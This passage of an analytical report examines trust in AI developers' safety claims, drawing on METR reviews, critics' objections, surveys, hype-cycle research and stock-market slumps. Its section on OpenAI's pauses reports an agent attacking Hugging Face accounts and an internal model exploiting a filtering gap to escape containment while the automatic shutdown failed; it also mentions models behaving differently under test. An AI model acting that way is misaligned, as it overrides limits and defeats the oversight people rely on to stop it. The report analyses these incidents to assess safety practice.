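Redactions may be the bigger obstacle. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had seen far more internal data. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low.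 It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, but readers can't fully check either judgment.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" company claims is premature, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can also judge the evaluators' work. The Bank of England did something similar when it released the code and data behind its forecast evaluation. Publishing evidence is harder for AI companies, because it may contain secrets that rivals could use.

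### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's safeguards failed more visibly in July 2026, when one of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and compromised accounts across four services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. The company admitted that its monitoring hadn't covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. It extended that monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also required staff to pause any activity they couldn't clear within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

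On 20 September, an internal model found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it offline, and used the gap to ask an external chatbot for help with a research question. The new system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

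OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out more detailed rules on 18 November. The most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually look for ways out. A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use or from staff use to release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

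OpenAI's response looks like correction as well as reassurance. It delayed valuable work, gave up computing power and discarded a training run, none of which it needed to do just to calm critics. The November rules also address the specific failures in September. Yet the August rules had looked thorough too, and they failed within five weeks at a step OpenAI could have rehearsed. The 35 seconds start from the order to halt, but in September 18 minutes passed before anyone acknowledged the alert, so a similar escape could still last a quarter of an hour. Regular drills run by outsiders, with published results, would be better evidence than the rules.

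Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said AI companies had in many cases not deployed internal safeguards. Chan and Manning have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the critics object to

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies faced resignations, open letters and lawsuits. The people behind them made different complaints, only some of which concerned whether a safety claim was true.

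METR and Cotra distrust the *evidence*. They think companies haven't shown what they assert, and better evidence would change their minds.

Others distrust the companies' motives. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement's signers object that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't show that its models were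 safe. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster.

Amodei had answered much of this in October in a public reply to another critic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. He argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays among the leaders, and lists decisions that cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards and support for state AI laws when they were unpopular. He defends the weaker commitments as necessary flexibility but accepts that Anthropic handled some things badly, including its letter to Congress.

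A company's sacrifices for safety are better evidence of good motives than its promises are. But they don't answer the signers' main objection, because a company can make real sacrifices and still take part in a race it considers dangerous. A better risk report wouldn't answer that objection either.

A third group of complaints is about *harm to users*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute,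 a research group, makes the related complaint that Anthropic worried about distant catastrophes from the start and neglected the ordinary errors and misuse of its current products.

The most ambitious lawsuit doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. The nonprofits accept those leaders' warnings but dispute the companies' right to continue despite the danger.

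| Critics | Main objection | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Cotra | The evidence doesn't support the claims | More and better evidence, open to outsiders |
| Signers of the November statement | The company races to build what it warns about | Binding limits, or a change of strategy |
| State attorneys general | A product sold as safe harmed its users | Safer products, or proof that the allegations are wrong |
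| Public Citizen and others | Companies impose a danger that they admit | A halt, or a court ruling that the work is lawful |

Outside graders mix several of these standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and criticised the wider industry for dropping bans on military work. Mistral, which ranked last, replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the approach penalises companies that let anyone download their models and let customers add the controls they need. A low grade may therefore reflect disagreement about who should control a model as well as evidence of danger.

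### Public trust and rising use

Surveys of the general public don't ask about risk reports, but several have repeated broader questions about AI.

| Question | Where | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited? (Pew Research Center) | United States | 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Do you trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly? (Gallup and Bentley University) | United States | 21% in 2023 | 31% in 2025 |
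| Are AI systems trustworthy? (University of Melbourne and KPMG) | 17 countries | 63% in 2022 | 56% in 2024–25 |
| Are you worried about AI? (University of Melbourne and KPMG) | The same 17 countries | 49% in 2022 | 62% in 2024–25 |

The results move in different directions because the questions differ. Americans became much more concerned about AI between 2021 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and stayed that way. Over the next two years, more of them trusted businesses with it, though most still didn't. Someone can worry about AI in general and still think companies are learning to handle it.

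Countries also differ more from one another than most of them have changed over time. Pew asked its question in 25 countries in 2025, and half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. In the Melbourne study of 47 countries, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Public trust in AI is therefore hard to treat as a single quantity that could rise and collapse.

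Use of AI has kept growing throughout. OpenAI reported over 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, and 1.2 billion weekly users in all by late September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year. These figures are evidence that people rely on AI for everyday tasks, but they do not measure confidence in developers' estimates of catastrophic risk.

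The figures on trust all come from before the summer of 2026, so they can't show whether the break-ins and pauses lowered it.

### Who trusted too much, and who too little

The developers come closest to overtrust. Before July, OpenAI relied on containment that it wasn't fully monitoring, and in August it relied on an automatic shutdown that failed when it was needed. In February, Anthropic called one risk "very low" based on a staff survey that couldn't support that conclusion. Both companies then made warranted corrections in response to the evidence. OpenAI stopped work and changed its rules. Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk, though METR's October review suggests that this correction was incomplete.

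METR hardly fits the pattern. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by models at the time was very low. It grew more critical as the models improved and the evidence failed to keep up.

It is harder to say whether the companies' fiercest critics have overcorrected. Some of them had never trusted the companies much. The Center for AI Safety warned in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, months before the break-ins became public, that looser commitments and faster development were reinforcing each other. METR's reviews do not support the conclusion that the incidents mean a catastrophe is imminent. But the November statement is mainly a judgment about Anthropic's conduct, and no record of how often its models fail could show that judgment to be too harsh.

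Public concern about AI rose years before any of these failures and has coexisted with growing use. In a cycle of overtrust and backlash, concern would rise after the failures. The timing does not show whether people are too worried, since nobody knows what level of concern the evidence on catastrophic risk would justify.

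## How far the earlier cases can predict trust in AI

If most technologies went through the same rise and fall in trust, the earlier cases could help predict how trust in AI will change. The best-known version of this idea is the *hype cycle*, a curve that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995 and updates every year.

### The hype cycle and its record

Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) describes five stages. In the first, a breakthrough or product launch attracts attention. At the "peak of inflated expectations", more people use the technology, but there is still more hype than proof. In the "trough of disillusionment", early users report poor performance and low returns. On the "slope of enlightenment", organisations learn how to adapt the technology to their needs, and at the "plateau of productivity" it becomes mainstream. Gartner estimates that a technology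 often takes three to five years to go through all five stages, though some never do.

The hype cycle curve plots expectations but not what the evidence supported, so a drop into the trough could be a warranted correction or an overcorrection. Expectations are also hard to measure. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman (2023) explain that researchers have used patents, news coverage and web searches as substitutes. Shi and Herniman found little academic work on hype cycles, and most of it tried to confirm that they exist. One such study examined several thousand public statements made about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008, and found signs of a hype cycle for all three fuels it covered.

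Broader checks of the hype cycle have been less favourable. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found "incongruences" with its reports. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), a venture capitalist reviewed old Gartner charts and found that the technologies on the first chart had very different fates. Object-oriented programming became so common that nobody talks about it, "emergent computing" disappeared, and speech recognition took decades longer than expected.

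The Economist estimated in 2024 that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment and then to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover. Together, these figures imply that out of 100 technologies, about 50 avoid that stage, 30 reach it and never recover, and 20 recover. Even those 20 recoveries don't show that people had been too pessimistic, because the technology may have improved in the meantime. In the simulations in *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference abstract, adoption recovers because the technology improves.

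*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) followed up a list made in advance, the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that the magazine Technology Review named between 2001 and 2005. Of the 33 with available sales figures, mostly for 2015, four had sales above $10 billion and 14 had less than $100 million. The magazine had missed smartphones and cloud computing. These results give a rough success rate for technologies that experts were excited about, but the rate depends on when sales are measured. Natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models, had sales of only $1–5 billion in Funk's count. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion.

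Informed people also disagree about which side of the curve's peak AI is on, so the curve can't help much with prediction. In August 2024, during a fall in share prices, Fortune (2024) reported that Gartner had placed generative AI past its peak and heading for the trough. About a year later, Ted Senator wrote that it was just approaching the peak. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, from the Spanish business school Esade, presents data suggesting that AI's popularity was still growing when Gartner's curve predicted a decline.

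### Senator's three endings

Senator compares language models with expert systems and leaves more than one outcome open. Interest is far greater this time. At the main American AI conference, nine paper titles contained the word "expert" in 1982, while the number of titles mentioning language models rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024. Yet Senator also cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

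Senator describes three ways in which a boom can end:

- *Disillusionment:* expectations were unrealistic, so funding dries up, companies shut down their pilots, and researchers avoid the term "AI". Senator thinks this happened to expert systems.
- *Realism:* the bubble deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and can't do, and they use it as one component of larger systems.
- *Explosion:* the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did after the hype of the late 1990s.

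Realism would be a warranted correction. Disillusionment would include an overcorrection only if people gave up on uses that work. An explosion would mean that the high expectations were justified, at least on average. Senator considers a slow deflation far more likely than the extremes, but doesn't rule out an explosion.

Senator was writing in about September 2025, and advances in AI's abilities since then have made an explosion more likely. Expert systems stalled partly because people had to write every rule by hand. Language models have kept improving, and within about a year they had solved a famous open problem in mathematics and could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. AI use has also spread well beyond pilot projects, to about half of American employees. But progress has been fastest in fields where computers can check the answers, so disillusionment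 is still possible elsewhere.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence for pessimism than it looks, because companies may have dropped AI pilots for managerial reasons, as Gill's follow-up found they often did with expert systems. Newer figures suggest that attitudes to AI are becoming more realistic. Gartner (2026) reports that only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, though more than 60% expect to within two years, and that worries about generative AI have shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth the money.

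More than one of these endings could happen at once. Investors could lose confidence while the technology exceeds researchers' expectations, and a company could decide that AI is excellent for programming and useless for customer service.

### Which earlier models AI resembles

An overall comparison of AI with one earlier model hides such differences. The table separates AI's everyday uses, such as writing code, from developers' claims that a catastrophe is unlikely. It lists six features that could plausibly affect trust, with the closest earlier example for each.

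| Feature | AI in everyday work | Claims that a catastrophe is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Often minutes, if the user can check the answer (weather forecasts) | Years, if ever (climate projections) |
| Rarity of the feared failure | Common, mostly small errors (expert systems) | No catastrophe so far (extreme losses in bank models) |
| Who grades the model | Users and outside testers as well as developers (weather forecasts) | Developers, and reviewers they choose to admit (bank models) |
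| Whether the thing measured reacts | Developers can train a model to do well on a test (bank models built to give low figures) | A model may behave differently when it recognises a test (people's responses to economic policy) |
| Breadth of use | Over a billion people, for many tasks (weather forecasts) | A few companies and governments, for a few large decisions (bank models) |
| Pace of improvement | Large gains within months (no close match) | Large gains within months (no close match) |

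Everyday AI is most like weather forecasting, where trust never collapsed for long. People who see many small errors can adjust their trust a little at a time. The comparison fails when users can't spot the errors, as in a summary of a long contract they haven't read. They may then keep trusting AI too much until an error does serious damage.

AI safety claims are most like bank risk models, whose good results in calm markets also proved little. But banks could check their models' figures against each day's losses. AI safety claims have no comparable daily check, so overtrust in them could last longer.

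This comparison depends on judgement because nobody has shown which features matter most. Someone who gave the most weight to slow feedback would expect safety claims to follow the history of climate projections instead, with a long dispute, opinion divided along political lines, and no single moment when trust collapses.

None of the earlier models changed as quickly as AI. Suppose an employee tries an AI model, finds that it gets 40% of tasks wrong, and stops using it. If the error rate halves every year, it will be 10% two years later. The employee still trusts AI to get 60% of tasks right, which was accurate at first but is now 30 points too low. This looks just like an overcorrection, even though the employee didn't overreact. A similar mismatch developed when people with sensible doubts about climate models in 1981 kept them as the evidence improved, but with AI it could happen in a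 year or two.

Fast improvement can also leave people too trusting, if they still rely on last year's reassuring safety test.

### Falling share prices and trust in models

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but this is not necessarily the start of a backlash. On 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4%, and the Nasdaq, which contains many technology companies, ended about 12% below its October record (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). By 1 December the S&P 500 had lost its gains for the year (Faridi, 2026, *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*).

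The reported reasons had little to do with how often AI models are right. Voters had just backed limits on data centres, and investors feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also reports worries about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States expected to add in 2028.

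Worries about returns come closest to a loss of trust in the models, since a product that often fails is hard to sell. But returns can also disappoint because competitors cut their prices or companies build too many data centres. Chip shares were already falling in October, even though demand was strong. CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026) reported record profits at chipmakers and continued heavy investment by technology companies. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) reported that AI shares fell again around the world on 20 November, a day after Anthropic's record-breaking stock-market debut.

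Earlier slumps were also poor guides to how much people would use AI. In August 2024, Fortune described a growing sense that the generative AI bubble had begun to deflate. In June 2026, the Associated Press article *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* reported that investors were having second thoughts about the industry's heavy spending. AI use kept growing after both reports.

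In a much older example, a share price collapsed while people went on using the product. Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* describes the Radio Corporation of America, whose shares rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell about 97%, to $15 in 1932. The shares had been overpriced, but radios worked, and Americans kept buying them throughout the 1930s.

An investment bust could still affect trust indirectly. Developers with less money might test their products less, and the products might get worse. Investors' disappointment could also spread to research funders, as it may have done after the expert systems boom. To detect either effect, researchers would need to ask users and funders what they believe, because share prices don't measure their trust.

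### Why four cases can't give a probability

The four earlier cases don't give a clear probability that AI will go through a full trust cycle, because it is unclear how many of them did. Academic economists fit the pattern fairly well but the Federal Reserve didn't, so macroeconometric models could count as one cycle, half a cycle or none.

Even with a clear count, we could learn very little from four cases about how common the cycle of overtrust and backlash is. Suppose exactly one had gone through the cycle, the four were a random sample, and every possible rate had seemed equally likely beforehand. The best estimate of the rate would then be (1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 33%, with a 95% range from about 5% to 72%.

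The cases also aren't a random sample, since people remember them partly because they seem to fit the pattern of overtrust followed by backlash. Nobody can correct for this bias because its size is unknown. Forgotten cases make the bias worse. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) presents the effort to make web pages understandable to software as a possible forgotten wave of AI, and that effort seldom appears on lists of AI's booms and busts.

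Goldfarb and Kirsch designed a better sample for a related question. They compared 58 technologies, deliberately including some that had financial bubbles and some that didn't. This can help identify what makes bubbles more likely, such as novice investors and a technology that lends itself to a good story. But because they chose which technologies to include, the share with bubbles isn't an estimate of how common bubbles are. To estimate a probability for models, researchers would need a list of models drawn up in advance and repeated measurements of both the models' reliability and people's trust in them.

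### Five conditional predictions

The earlier cases are more useful for predicting what will happen if a particular event occurs first. Each of these predictions comes with a result that would count against it.

1. **If chip shares are still at least 20% below their 2026 peak at the end of 2027, American employees will be using AI at least as widely as they do now.** Companies that used expert systems grew more confident while their suppliers were closing, and radio survived a far worse crash. A clear fall in Gallup's figure for employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year, which was 53% in the third quarter of 2026, would count against this.

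2. **If companies cancel many of their AI agent projects, wrong answers will be the main reason in fewer than half of the cases.** Gartner forecasts that, by the end of 2027, companies will have scrapped more than 40% of such projects over cost, doubtful benefits or weak risk controls. That would resemble what Gill found for expert systems. A similar follow-up that blamed most cancellations on the agents' mistakes would count against the prediction.

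3. **If an AI system fails badly in public, people will cut back on that kind of system much more than on others.** The Met Office dropped its public seasonal forecasts but kept its daily ones, and supervisors barred banks' own models mainly for securitised products. The prediction would be wrong if an AI agent destroyed a company's records and, six months later, the use of ordinary chatbots had fallen by as large a share as the use of agents. The damage that expert systems may have done to other AI research is a reason for doubt.

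4. **If a developer still bases a safety claim mainly on what its models can't do once time horizons pass 100 hours, METR will stop agreeing that the risk is low.** At the current rate, horizons would reach that length around the middle of 2027. METR already doubts Anthropic's safeguards, so it has less excuse for overtrust than banks had in 2007. Continued agreement on the same grounds would count against the prediction.

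5. **If a scandal exposes misconduct at an AI company but no new failure of its models, average public trust will recover within a year, while the gap between political groups will widen.** Trust in environmental scientists broadly followed this course after the stolen emails. The prediction would fail if a survey with the same wording before and a year after the scandal showed a lasting drop of more than 5 points, or similar changes in every group. This is the weakest of the five because it relies on a single case, and people may be less forgiving of companies than of scientists.
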